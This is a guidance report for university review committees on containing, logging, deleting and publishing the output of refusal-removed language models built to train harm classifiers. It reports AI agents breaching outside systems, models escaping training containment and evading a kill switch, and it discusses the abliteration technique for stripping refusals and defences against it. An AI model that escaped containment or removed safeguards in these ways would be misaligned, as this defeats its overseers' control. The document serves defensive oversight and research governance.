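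OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

### Later measures at OpenAI and elsewhere

OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access during training. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the monitoring system detected the access within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

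OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly separate tasks. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming training, but the results are a good reason not to rely on a single barrier.

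OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that a central system can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system also halts the output if the system itself fails. This should prevent another delay like the one in September, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when staff had the information and decided to let the test continue.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before each move to a wider group. During research, the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. The same reasoning applies to a de-aligned model throughout its life.

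Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three incidents in which Claude models, running without their cyber safeguards for a test, gained access to real computer systems. The models could reach the internet because of a configuration error in an outside organisation's test environment. OpenAI has reported incidents at two of its testing partners. A university that lends its model or data to a partner should therefore run its own tests of the partner's isolation.

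Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the security of model weights, isolation during training and testing, and review before staff use a model. Developers publish much less about the everyday handling of helpful-only models, such as who may use one, where its output goes and when it is deleted. This handling is the part of developers' work most like a university's own, and universities have no industry standard to copy for it.

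### Controls for a university group

A university group does not need a control room, because it can unplug its machine, but it can easily repeat one of OpenAI's smaller mistakes, losing track of copies of a model. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that every job using the main model's family was shut down and the weights were locked away. Six days later they found another version in use. A doctoral student who has tried a model on a laptop, a lab server and a shared cluster could just as easily miss a copy, so the team should start with a list of every copy of the weights and the data, and update it whenever someone makes another.

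The following controls are within reach of a small group.

| Control | What it prevents | How its failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine | Outsiders reaching the model, and files leaving over the network | A test connection to an outside address succeeds |
| Named users | Use by people nobody has approved | Someone who has left the team can still log in |
| Log of generation runs | Unapproved subjects or too many answers | The machine has worked for longer than the log can explain |
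| Encrypted storage | A lost laptop or stolen drive exposing its contents | A spot check opens a file without the key |
| Data kept apart from weights | One theft exposing everything | One account or drive gives access to both |
| Deletion date | Old copies that nobody remembers or protects | A search after the date finds files |
| Incident contact | Delay while people work out who is in charge | Nobody answers a practice call |

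A small public model can probably run on a machine that blocks all outgoing connections except those the work needs. A project on weapons or serious cyberattacks should use a machine with no network connection at all. A machine that cannot reach the internet directly may still reach it through another computer, so the team should test every connection the machine has. They should repeat the test weekly and after any network change, since a change made for another purpose can open a gap.

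Shared university clusters need particular care because administrators can often read users' files, and automatic backups can copy those files to places the team doesn't know about. Cloud folders on a laptop cause the same problem.

Watching for large transfers protects a model's weights much better than the text the model generates. In 2025, Anthropic described limiting the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At one megabyte a second, copying the 16 gigabytes of a typical model with 8 billion parameters would take nearly four and a half hours. But 2,000 fraud scripts of 300 words each take up about 3.6 megabytes, which could be copied in under four seconds and is too little data for any sensible volume limit to catch.

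**Users and logs.** Each person should have their own account, which expires when their part of the project ends. The log should record who ran the model, when, on which subject and how many answers it wrote, along with the digital fingerprint of the weights. The prompts and answers should be kept in the encrypted data store, and the log can link to them. Someone outside the team should hold a copy of the log, because a person who misuses the model may also edit the record.

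A reviewer can compare the log with the machine's record of how long its processor worked. Suppose the team has approval for 500 answers, and the log shows 500 that took about ten seconds each. Those answers account for about 1.4 hours. If the processor was busy for nine hours, the team should explain the other 7.6. The explanation may be innocent, such as a failed run, but the team should have logged that too.

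Encryption protects a file only until someone opens it. Annotators have to read the model's output, and may be tempted to email themselves a spreadsheet of it. The team can have them read it on a university machine that blocks downloads. This won't stop someone from photographing the screen, but it does prevent the most likely accidental leak. Annotators should also not paste the output into a commercial AI service for help with labelling, because that sends a copy to another company.

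Most annotators never need the model, and the person who runs the model rarely needs the finished dataset, so separating the two causes little inconvenience. Separating the text from the experts' verdicts on it also helps. In the earlier fraud example, the specialists' sorting created nearly all the added risk. If the team stores the convincing and unconvincing scripts together, labeled with random numbers, and keeps the verdicts in another encrypted file, a thief who takes only the scripts still has to sort them.

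The team can plant a few invented scripts in each person's copy of the dataset, using different ones for each copy. If the dataset turns up online, the team can use those scripts to tell whose copy it came from. This doesn't help with leaks that nobody finds, and the main benefit may be that people take more care when they know about the scripts.

These controls take time, so a committee should not demand all of them for every project. A team generating ordinary insults with a popular small model needs named users, a log and a deletion date. A team generating fraud scripts should put most of its effort into protecting the curated text.

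### Deleting the weights and the text

The team should set separate deletion dates for the weights and the text. It can usually delete the weights as soon as it has finished generating the text. If it altered a public model, it can keep a record of the original file and the changes so that it can recreate the model if another researcher questions the results. It has to keep the text longer to train and test the classifier.

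Deleting a file often leaves its contents on the drive, and backups may hold more copies. If the team encrypted everything from the start, it can destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten ones. Any copy that someone has already decrypted stays readable, so a person who did not do the deleting should then check the list of copies and search for others.

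Rules on keeping research data can conflict with deleting the harmful text a model produces. US federal grant rules generally require recipients to keep project records for three years after their final financial report. The university should decide before the work starts whether the harmful text counts as a project record. If it does, the team could give one encrypted copy to the university's data office and delete the rest. Deletion should also wait if an incident is under investigation. After the July incident, OpenAI encrypted its research prototype and restricted access to it, which kept the evidence available.

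### Responding to an incident

The incident contact should be someone outside the research team who has the authority to stop the work and a deputy to cover holidays. OpenAI's 30-minute rule suits a company that loses a great deal whenever it halts a large training run. A small text-generation job is easy to restart, so a university contact should stop it first and investigate afterwards.

Anyone on the project should be able to call the contact directly, including annotators and students who suspect their own supervisor. OpenAI has a comparable rule for publishing incidents. 日本時事新聞 reports that any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and that when staff disagree, an internal safety group decides.

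If the contact suspects a leak, the first steps are to disconnect the machine, preserve the logs and change the passwords and encryption keys. The list of copies will show what could have leaked. If an outsider has obtained the data, the contact should tell the committee within a day, even if the details are still uncertain.

The committee can then redo the estimate of marginal risk with the chance of leakage set at 100 per cent. For the hypothetical fraud dataset, the expected loss rises from $15,000 to:

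0.60 × 0.10 × $5,000,000 = $300,000

A loss of that size justifies several days of work by several people. They can ask hosting sites to remove the file, and send them its fingerprint so the sites can block exact copies. They can also warn the banks that the scripts imitate and offer them the classifier, which may detect the leaked scripts better than any other filter because it was trained on them.

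A public notice can describe what happened without repeating the harmful text or helping anyone find it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is a reasonable example. It describes what Claude did on other organisations' websites but leaves out their names, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses. The company also notified each government agency involved. A university should report near misses in the same way, because other groups may be using the same faulty setup.

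### Protecting the people who read the output

Harmful text can hurt the people who read it even if nothing leaks. In a 2024 study, Spence and colleagues surveyed more than 200 content moderators. Those who saw distressing material more frequently reported higher levels of psychological distress and secondary trauma, which is symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering. The link was weaker among moderators with supportive colleagues. These results are consistent with the material causing the distress, though a single survey cannot prove that it did.

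Legal cases also suggest that the harm can be serious. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, more than 140 former Facebook moderators were diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to evidence reported in December 2024. They were suing the company, so they may not be typical of moderators.

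Much of that work involved images and video. In 2021, OpenAI gave the outsourcing company Sama a text-labelling job that is closer to a classifier project. Workers in Kenya labelled passages about sexual abuse, violence and other harms so that OpenAI could train a filter. *TIME* reported in January 2023 that all four workers it interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. They put the workload at 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it was 70. Four interviews cannot show how common the harm was, but they are a good reason not to assume that text is safe to read.

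University annotators usually read far less. If two people each spend a minute on every one of 2,000 answers, the reading takes about 67 hours. Split among four annotators, that is about 17 hours each, or nine working days at two hours a day. Reading a random sample of 500 answers would take each annotator about four hours. The two-hour daily limit is a judgement, since research has not established a threshold, and some topics will need a lower limit.

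A project's hazard tier is a poor guide to how its output will affect readers. Racist abuse is in the lowest tier, but it may be much more distressing to read than a technical description of a cyberattack, especially for someone it targets. Teams should therefore explain on the registration form how they will protect their annotators, even when the project needs no approval.

Annotators should see a description of the material before they agree to read it, and be able to refuse a subject or stop without losing pay. Students may find it hard to say no to a supervisor who will later write their references, so they should be able to tell someone else instead. The researchers need the same protection. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) counts everyone who handles or publishes harmful text among the people it can harm.

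There is less evidence about what helps. In a 2019 study at Google, showing violent images in grey improved reviewers' mood, but text has no equivalent. Given the survey's finding about colleagues, annotators should probably work at the same time as others and meet regularly to talk about the material, with a counsellor available to anyone who wants one. The project lead should watch for people who start skipping items, work unusually fast or disagree more often with the other annotators. Someone should also speak to each annotator about a month after the reading ends, since symptoms can appear late.

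## Deciding what to publish and release

A team can no longer contain what it publishes, because nobody can recall a file that strangers have copied. But a team that publishes nothing does not help anyone else build better filters. A classifier project produces several outputs, and the team can decide separately whether to release each one.

The table gives a starting point for a tier 2 project, such as one on fraud. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

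| Item | Value to defenders | Value to misusers | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings, such as which training data worked best | High | Low | Publish |
| Method for building the classifier | High | Low | Publish |
| Code | High, because others can check and reuse it | Low, unless it also alters models or generates harmful text | Publish without those parts |
| Classifier | Very high | Moderate, because they can practise against it | Publish, or host it if evasion would be serious |
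| Harmful requests | High for testing | Usually low | Publish after checking them |
| Harmful completions | High for the few teams that train answer classifiers | Low for clumsy scripts, high for a sorted collection | Controlled access |
| Altered weights | Low | Low for a common small model, high for a strong one | Withhold |

The easiest decision is to withhold the altered weights. Other researchers gain little from downloading them because they can usually get a similar model themselves, and each upload makes such models harder to remove from public circulation. Deciding whether to publish the requests sent to the model is also fairly easy, but somebody has to read them first because a request for help correcting a dangerous recipe may contain the recipe.

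Whether to release the classifier is a harder decision, because anyone with a copy can privately rewrite a scam email until it passes. A team that hosts the classifier on its own server can notice someone submitting fifty versions of the same email. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes the same advantage for developers of hosted models. But hosting costs money, and many companies cannot send their customers' private messages to a university. For a fraud classifier, wide use probably matters more than secrecy, since criminals can already test their emails on ordinary spam filters.

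### The debate over publishing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for these decisions in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm or helps someone cause it. Three of his categories are useful here:

- A **data hazard** lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
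- An **idea hazard** lies in a general idea, which a capable person can develop without the details.
- An **attention hazard** arises when someone points out that information already available is worth using.

Harmful completions are mostly a data hazard, as were the disputed details of the bird-flu experiments. A new way to remove refusals is mostly an idea hazard. Applicants are most likely to overlook the attention hazard, because it seems enough to say that the information is already public. A paper that ranks forty de-aligned models by how well they write fraud scripts reveals no secrets, but it saves a fraudster the trouble of testing them. The team can usually report the same result without naming the model that ranked first.

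OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in stages in 2019. When it announced the model in February, it published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one for spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied possible misuse, and OpenAI released a collection of the model's output so that others could build detectors. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

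Supporters could say that caution had few drawbacks and produced useful research, while critics could say that the danger had never been serious. The lack of misuse doesn't show who was right, because few people had the full model during those nine months. OpenAI also had less control over the delay than it seemed to have, because a staged release gives defenders time only until others catch up, and two graduate students published their own replica in August.

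A classifier team could still release its work in stages. It could publish the classifier first, then share the harmful completions with a few other groups, and decide about wider access a year later. Companies would then have a chance to install the classifier before anyone outside the project has the completions.

Security researchers have long argued that publishing a software flaw helps defenders, because the maker can then fix it. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe questioned whether this reasoning carries over to AI in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Their framework comes down to five questions:

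1. Would misusers have got the knowledge anyway?
2. Can they understand it and put it to use?
3. Will publication lead more people to work on a defence?
4. Is an effective defence possible?
5. How hard is it to get the defence to everyone who needs it?

The answers to the last two questions are usually favourable for software, because a company can write a fix and send it to millions of machines. They are often less favourable for AI research, since no update will stop people from believing a convincing lie. For a fraud dataset, the classifier is a defence, but thousands of banks and email providers would have to install it.

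The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include companies, universities and charities, made six procedural recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It asked researchers to discuss the possible harmful consequences of their work, and research leaders to consider those consequences early and praise people who point them out. It also asked conferences and journals to consider these consequences in peer review, with a separate process for papers that raise serious concerns.

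These recommendations are sensible, but a team could follow all of them and still not know whether to upload its dataset. The most useful recommendation is to consider the consequences early. An applicant who must fill in the table's release column before generating anything may realise that nobody will ever be able to use some of the text.

### A drug company's toxic molecules

Fabio Urbina and colleagues faced a publication decision of this kind in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). Their small American company used software that designed possible medicines and avoided molecules it predicted would be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, they set the software to favor toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and some new molecules predicted to be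 more poisonous.

Nobody made any of the molecules. The predictions may have been wrong, and making a nerve agent takes skill, equipment and chemicals that many governments control. The experiment therefore showed only that one step towards a weapon had become easier.

The researchers published the finding but withheld the molecules and the details someone would need to repeat the work. They acknowledged that deleting the results had limits, writing that "we cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them". Publication carried an attention hazard because it revealed to everyone that ordinary drug-design software could generate such molecules. But the researchers had worked in the field for years without thinking of this, and other companies had probably missed it too. Those companies could understand the warning without seeing the list of molecules, so withholding it deprived defenders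 of almost nothing.

Releasing a classifier can create the same risk as the company's toxicity predictions, which were a safety feature for avoiding poisons but could also help someone find them. A classifier that only separates fraud from ordinary email would be little use to a criminal in this way, but one trained on specialists' verdicts about which scripts are convincing could pick out the convincing ones for anyone who downloaded it. The specialists' sorting is what made the hypothetical fraud dataset risky. A team should train the version it releases on simple harmful and harmless labels, and keep the verdicts on quality private.

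### The 2024 refusal paper as a test case

Arditi and colleagues first described a cheap way to remove refusals in an April 2024 forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, with a demonstration that readers could run. They saw no new risk in publishing it because retraining could already remove refusals, and the models' developers had also published versions without safety training. In the paper that followed in June, they were slightly more cautious and accepted that the method "marginally lowers the bar".

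Publishing *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* certainly contributed to the later spread of altered models, since thousands of them now carry the name of an adaptation of its technique. In a later comment, the paper's supervisor recalls thinking that publication was clearly fine, because anyone who really wanted an unrestricted model could retrain one, and only one such person had to share the result for everyone to have it. The supervisor now says this reasoning was wrong about demand. Editing was easier and cheaper than retraining, and other people wrote good software libraries and tutorials for it.

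The libraries and tutorials make it hard to say how much the paper itself caused. Output rose most sharply about a year and a half after the post, when a new tool automated the work. That tool might not have existed without the paper, but the paper might have reached few people beyond researchers if there had been no tool or tutorials.

The supervisor still thinks unrestricted open models would have been available either way. This is very likely true, because retrained ones already existed. But nobody appears to have measured whether the extra models gave many people abilities they would otherwise have lacked.

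Others would probably have found the method fairly soon. By early 2024, researchers had published several ways to find the direction for a concept inside a model and to strengthen or erase it. One team had found directions for harmfulness, though it did not report using them to get past refusals. The project's supervisor thought it was standard wisdom that most concepts had a single direction, and says the project was a fallback after a more ambitious one struggled.

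Some evidence points the other way. In 2023, Nina Rimsky and colleagues found a refusal direction but could not use it to get past refusals when the model wrote open-ended answers. Rimsky later joined the team that succeeded. The last step was therefore not obvious even to someone who had come close, and withholding the method might have delayed others by a year or so.

Delaying publication helps only if someone acts during the delay. Security researchers often warn a software maker privately and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. A team that finds a weakness in someone else's classifier should do the same, because the developer can retrain the classifier. Private warning would have achieved less in 2024, because developers could have strengthened their next models but could not have repaired those already downloaded.

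Several defences followed. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* reported training models to give longer, more detailed refusals, which are harder to remove. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, September 2026) described a defence that plants a decoy signal in the model, so that the usual editing methods remove the decoy and leave the refusal in place. This defence takes about two minutes to run on a single graphics processor.

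The table gives their results for one model with 8 billion parameters. Each figure is the share of harmful requests that the model answered after the attack.

| Attack | No defence | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard editing | 85.1% | 1.8% |
| An automated tool | 88.7% | 18.0% |
| Repeated editing that adapts to the defence | Not reported | Up to 65% |

The decoy also kept the standard attack's success rate below 10 per cent in five other model families. But the last row is discouraging, and the older, more expensive defences did little better. The best one that Muhamed and colleagues tested against the adaptive attack still let through up to 58 per cent. They did not test attackers who retrain the model. They also assumed that the attacker has never had an unprotected copy, so the decoy can help only a developer who is about to release a new model.

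The paper does well on the first and third of Shevlane and Dafoe's five questions, because misusers already had another method and publication led people to work on defences. It does badly on the fifth, because more than two years later the defences are partial and each developer has to choose to use them.

The paper also had a large effect on research. Its supervisor counts more than 400 citations and says that it inspired at least some work inside every leading AI company. The supervisor thinks that none of the paper's other effects was very large and that this benefit outweighs them. That may be right, but people seldom judge their own most successful paper impartially. Stokel-Walker reported in Transformer in November 2026 that Arditi, by contrast, feels torn.

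Publishing the finding was reasonable, but the claim that it added no new risk was too strong, because the researchers asked whether a determined person could already remove refusals and paid less attention to how many more people would do so once it became easy. When an applicant says that a method is already known, a reviewer should ask how many more people would use it if it became easier. Releasing the ready-made demonstration is harder to defend than publishing the finding, since ease of use turned out to matter so much. But the method was simple enough that withholding the demonstration would probably have delayed others by weeks rather than years.

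### What recent papers release

Researchers who alter models now often withhold part of their work, but they disagree about which part. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, published their findings and method and promised to release the code and datasets, but withheld the altered weights. Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, released their testing code, cleaned prompts and overall scores, but withheld the altered models and harmful outputs.

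If a team publishes everything needed to recreate a model's weights, withholding the weights stops only people who lack the skill or, for a very large model, the hardware to recreate them. A reviewer should therefore ask what a stranger could rebuild from all the released items together.

A release plan also has to be consistent. In the summary of *EvoHarmBench*, a test of content-moderation systems, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) promise to release the full data, framework and code. In their ethics section, they say they are releasing only the framework, and only to researchers who accept responsible-use terms. They later describe a released benchmark that contains the harmful text with personal details removed. A single list of every item, with a release decision beside each, would have prevented the confusion.

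Use agreements are another common approach. Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, collected 3,022 posts in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili to train classifiers that detect online abuse of women. Anyone who wants the dataset must first agree to use it for its intended purpose, and the researchers forbid using it to train harmful text generators.

They also chose the Creative Commons licence CC BY, which lets people copy, adapt and share the material for any purpose if they give credit. This licence conflicts with the agreement. Someone who gets the dataset from a friend may see only the licence and reasonably conclude that anything is allowed. A team that wants its conditions to apply to everyone who receives the data needs a licence that contains them.

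Zhang and colleagues handled their most sensitive posts better. They used some posts that expose someone's private details, or threaten to, in their experiments, but left all such posts out of the release. Existing classifiers missed at least 62 per cent of these posts in Swahili, while the best new one missed 31 per cent. The figures are rough because the test contained only 13 such posts, but they suggest that a team can pass on much of the benefit of dangerous text by releasing a classifier trained on it and keeping the text private.

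Some teams may prefer to delete the harmful text. This works well before release but badly afterwards, because copies can survive. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three controversial datasets of pictures of people. The creators of two withdrew them in 2019, but researchers kept using them through surviving copies and new datasets built from them.

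Deleting everything also prevents outsiders from checking the work. If a team destroys its fraud scripts after reporting that its classifier catches 95 per cent of them, readers cannot verify the figure. An independent researcher can still repeat the test if the university's data office keeps an encrypted copy of the scripts.

### Controlled access to harmful completions

Controlled access means sharing data only with identified people who accept conditions. Medical researchers and statistical agencies have used it for decades with private records. British statisticians developed a checklist called the Five Safes, which covers the people, the project, the place where they use the data, the data itself and the results they publish.

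Most of this also applies to harmful text. The team would check who the applicant is, why they need the text and where they will keep it, and would remove anything their project doesn't require. Checking results before publication matters less than it does for medical data, where a table can accidentally identify a patient. A classifier's overall score is unlikely to reveal a fraud script, although printed examples could.

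There are three main ways to give access, and the safest one that meets the applicant's need is usually the best:

- **Testing on request.** The applicant sends in a classifier, the team runs it on the harmful completions, and the applicant gets back only the scores.
- **A supervised machine.** The applicant works with the text on the team's computer, which blocks downloads.
- **A copy.** The applicant receives an encrypted file and signs an agreement.

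Testing classifiers on request is enough for outsiders who only want to compare them, as most probably do. Someone who submits many slightly different classifiers can gradually tune one to the hidden test, but a limit of a few submissions a month largely prevents this. The team should also run each classifier on an isolated machine, since the submitted file could contain code that copies the data.

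Copies are riskier because each recipient is another possible source of a leak. In the earlier fraud example, the dataset had a 5 per cent chance of leaking, and a leak would cause an expected loss of $300,000. Suppose that ten groups, including the original team, hold copies, and each has the same independent 5 per cent chance. The chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or 40 per cent

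The marginal risk rises from $15,000 to about $120,000. That increase might be justified if nine more groups build much better filters, but a team that approves each request separately may never notice the total. The committee should set a maximum number of copies at the start.

A written agreement should name the people who may open the file, forbid them to share it or use it to train a text generator, set a deletion date, and require them to report a leak within a day. The recipient's university should sign it too, because a student who breaks the agreement may have left by the time anyone finds out. The team's own university has to name a permanent custodian, because team members may leave too.

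The strongest objection to controlled access is that it favours insiders. A committee may trust a well-known laboratory and hesitate over a small group in Nairobi that may understand local fraud much better. Published criteria, a deadline for replies and a way to appeal would reduce this unfairness. Testing on request would also help, because requesters who never receive the text don't need to be trusted with it.

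Tier 1 text does not usually need controlled access. A public dataset with a content warning is more useful, as long as the team removes real people's details. For tier 3 text, a team should normally offer only testing on request.

### What the NeurIPS checklist can enforce

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires authors to attach a checklist to each paper. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors must answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and give a short reason. In its guidelines, NeurIPS suggests usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. It acknowledges that providing effective safeguards is difficult and asks authors to "make a best faith effort".

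Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) completed a checklist for *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, an example of ordinary research. They answered "not applicable" on safeguards because they were not releasing a trained model or any other high-risk item. They answered "no" on whether they discussed the work's good and bad effects on society because it was mainly foundational. Both answers are reasonable for a study of how models learn from messy text.

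A team that had kept a de-aligned model and 2,000 fraud scripts for a year could also truthfully answer "not applicable" to the question on safeguards if it released neither. The question is about release, so it does not cover how the team stored the material or whether anyone reviewed the project. It also mentions only data and models, so a team that published a new method for removing refusals, with no model attached, might think it did not apply. A separate question on broader impacts might cover the method, but the authors again decide how to answer.

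Other parts of the checklist encourage openness. Authors have to explain how someone could reproduce their results and whether they are sharing their data and code. Under the guidelines, reviewers cannot reject a paper just because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new benchmark. This could pressure a team whose main contribution is a dataset of harmful completions to release it. The guidelines allow limited access, such as access for registered users, when a model is closed. A team could reasonably propose the same for its dataset, and should explain the arrangement in the paper.

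No published study appears to examine how authors answer the safeguards question, so nobody knows how often "not applicable" is wrong. The closest evidence is a 2024 NeurIPS experiment that Alexander Goldberg and colleagues describe in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. Authors volunteered 234 papers, and a language model commented on their checklist answers. More than 70 per cent of survey respondents found the assistant useful, but the researchers also found that invented justifications could win better ratings from it. Such justifications might also fool a human reviewer with several papers to read, because the checklist provides no way to inspect a server or confirm that a team has deleted a file.

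The conference also acts late. Many AI researchers post their papers online before or during peer review, often with links to their code and data, so people may have already downloaded a dataset by the time a reviewer objects to it.

The university's committee is in a better position because it already knows what the team holds. It should ask for the list of items and release decisions in the original application, and again before the team posts anything online. In tier 2, the reviewer who approved the project can compare the final paper with the plan in about an hour. In tier 3, a specialist in the subject should read the whole paper, including the appendices and example outputs, because a machine-learning researcher may not recognise which details are dangerous.

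## A worked review of one project

The project, people, dates and results in this section are invented. A university group wants to train a classifier that reads a chatbot's answers and blocks the harmful ones. The researchers plan to remove the refusals from an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, then have it write 150,000 dialogues, split equally among harassment, fraud and chemical weapons.

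The application arrives on 1 March. The reviewer splits it into three because its topics belong in different hazard tiers and the group shouldn't have to wait for a debate about nerve agents before starting its work on insults. Some biosafety committees also keep approvals narrow. Under the University of Alabama's *Project Registration* rules, one approval cannot cover distinct projects, and the university keeps a written record even of work that turns out to be exempt.

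### The questions and answers

The reviewer's form borrows from published ones. In Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, researchers describe each risk, state a principle for reducing it and make a concrete commitment. The University of Iowa's *Template for Risk Mitigation Plan* has separate entries for the researcher's assessment and the committee's, so a later reader can see where they differed.

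| Question | The group's answer | The reviewer's note |
|---|---|---|
| What have you tried without an altered model? | A classifier trained on published data caught 88% of harmful answers about harassment and 61% about fraud. We found no test set for chemical weapons. | On fake invoices and investment scams it caught only 48%. That is the gap to fill. |
| Where will the model come from? | We will alter the developer's official file ourselves. Its licence allows this. | Clear provenance. |
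| What is the closest public equivalent? | Someone has posted an altered copy of the same model. It did as well as ours on 100 fraud requests. | The weights add little risk for fraud. The group did not compare them on chemistry. |
| Why 50,000 dialogues on each subject? | A published study used sets of that size. | This explains the number but does not justify it. |
| What could a stranger do with the text? | Very little with the harassment. The fraud might save a criminal some time. The chemistry will be too incomplete to use. | How does the group know the chemistry will be incomplete? |
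| How will you check? | A chemist will read a random sample of 300 dialogues. | Work out what 300 can show. |

The study the group had in mind exists. Martin and Roger had a set of 50,000 conversations about chemical harm, with answers from a helpful-only model. But because it was an Anthropic project, it is a better reason to ask a developer for help than to create a second collection at a university.

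The group's main risk entry for fraud follows the Stanford pattern. The risk is that a thief could use the dialogues as scripts. The principle is to hold no more convincing text than the classifier needs. The commitment is to label each dialogue only as harmful or harmless, and never to rank them by how persuasive they are.

Applicants can complete a form without reconsidering their project. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025), students rated the risk of real student projects before and after working through questions adapted from a US government guide, and their ratings barely changed on average. The reviewer therefore looks for answers that commit the group to something, and sends back the answer about incomplete chemistry.

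### Harassment and fraud

Harassment is in the lowest tier, so the group can start as soon as it registers, on 2 March. The reviewer suggests that 50,000 dialogues is far more than the classifier is likely to need, but has no power to reduce the number and doesn't try to.

The reviewer's one legal concern is that a model with no refusals might write sexual abuse of a child into a harassment scene, which no tier permits. The group agrees that every prompt will specify adult, invented characters and exclude sexual content. The researchers will also filter the output before anyone reads it, and will stop and call the university's lawyers if the material appears anyway.

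Fraud needs one reviewer's approval, which the group gets on 12 March, nine working days after applying. The conditions are:

- The model writes 2,000 dialogues, all about fake invoices and investment scams. The group can ask for more if the classifier improves on real examples.
- The dialogues use invented people and companies, and contain no working links or account numbers.
- Nobody ranks or edits the dialogues to make them more convincing.
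- The model runs on an isolated machine, and the group keeps a list of every copy of the weights and the text.
- Someone outside the group reads a random sample of 300.

The first condition cuts the request by 96 per cent, and the group objects that a classifier might need the variety of a larger set. The group may be right, and it can check by training on the first batch. It does so in April, and the classifier now catches 69 per cent of the two kinds of fraud it had been weak on, up from 48. The reviewer approves a second batch of 2,000, which raises the figure only to 70 per cent, and the group decides not to ask for a third.

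### What a sample of 300 can show

The group proposes to treat all 50,000 chemistry dialogues as safe to keep if the chemist reads a sample of 300 and finds no complete, workable procedure.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the dialogues contains such a procedure. The chance that a random sample of *n* dialogues misses all of them is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To find the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, the reviewer sets this chance at 5 per cent and solves for *p*. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer for a small *p* is roughly:

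*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 dialogues, it gives an upper limit of 3/300, or 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The set could therefore still contain up to 500 complete procedures. If it contained more, a sample of 300 would be clean less than one time in twenty.

| Dialogues read, with nothing prohibited found | Highest plausible rate | Prohibited dialogues in 50,000 |
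|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

At a minute each, 30,000 readings take 500 hours, or 250 working days for one person reading two hours a day. The rule overstates the work because it ignores that each dialogue the chemist reads leaves fewer unread. Allowing for this, about 22,500 clean readings would rule out five or more prohibited dialogues. Ruling out even one would take 47,500, nearly the whole set.

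These figures also assume that the chemist never misses anything. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence on the harms of medical treatments, warns against concluding from "zero events" that a treatment is harmless, and raises the question of how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the chemist recognises only 80 per cent of workable procedures, the limit after 300 clean readings rises to 1.25 per cent (3 / (300 × 0.8)), or 625 of the 50,000 dialogues. Even if the chemist read all 50,000 and just one were prohibited, the chemist would have a one in five chance of missing it.

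The way the group draws the sample matters too. It would be convenient to pick 20 scenarios and read 15 dialogues from each, but dialogues from one scenario tend to resemble each other, so the fifteenth adds less information than the first. Vets have the same problem when they test several cows from one herd. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a standard correction called the design effect:

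*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1) × ρ

Here *b* is the number of items from each group, and ρ measures how alike they are, with 0 meaning no more alike than any others and 1 meaning identical. With 15 dialogues per scenario and an assumed ρ of 0.2, *D* is 3.8. The 300 readings then give only as much information as about 79 independent ones, and the limit rises to 3.8 per cent, or about 1,900 dialogues. Drawing each dialogue at random from the full set avoids this problem.

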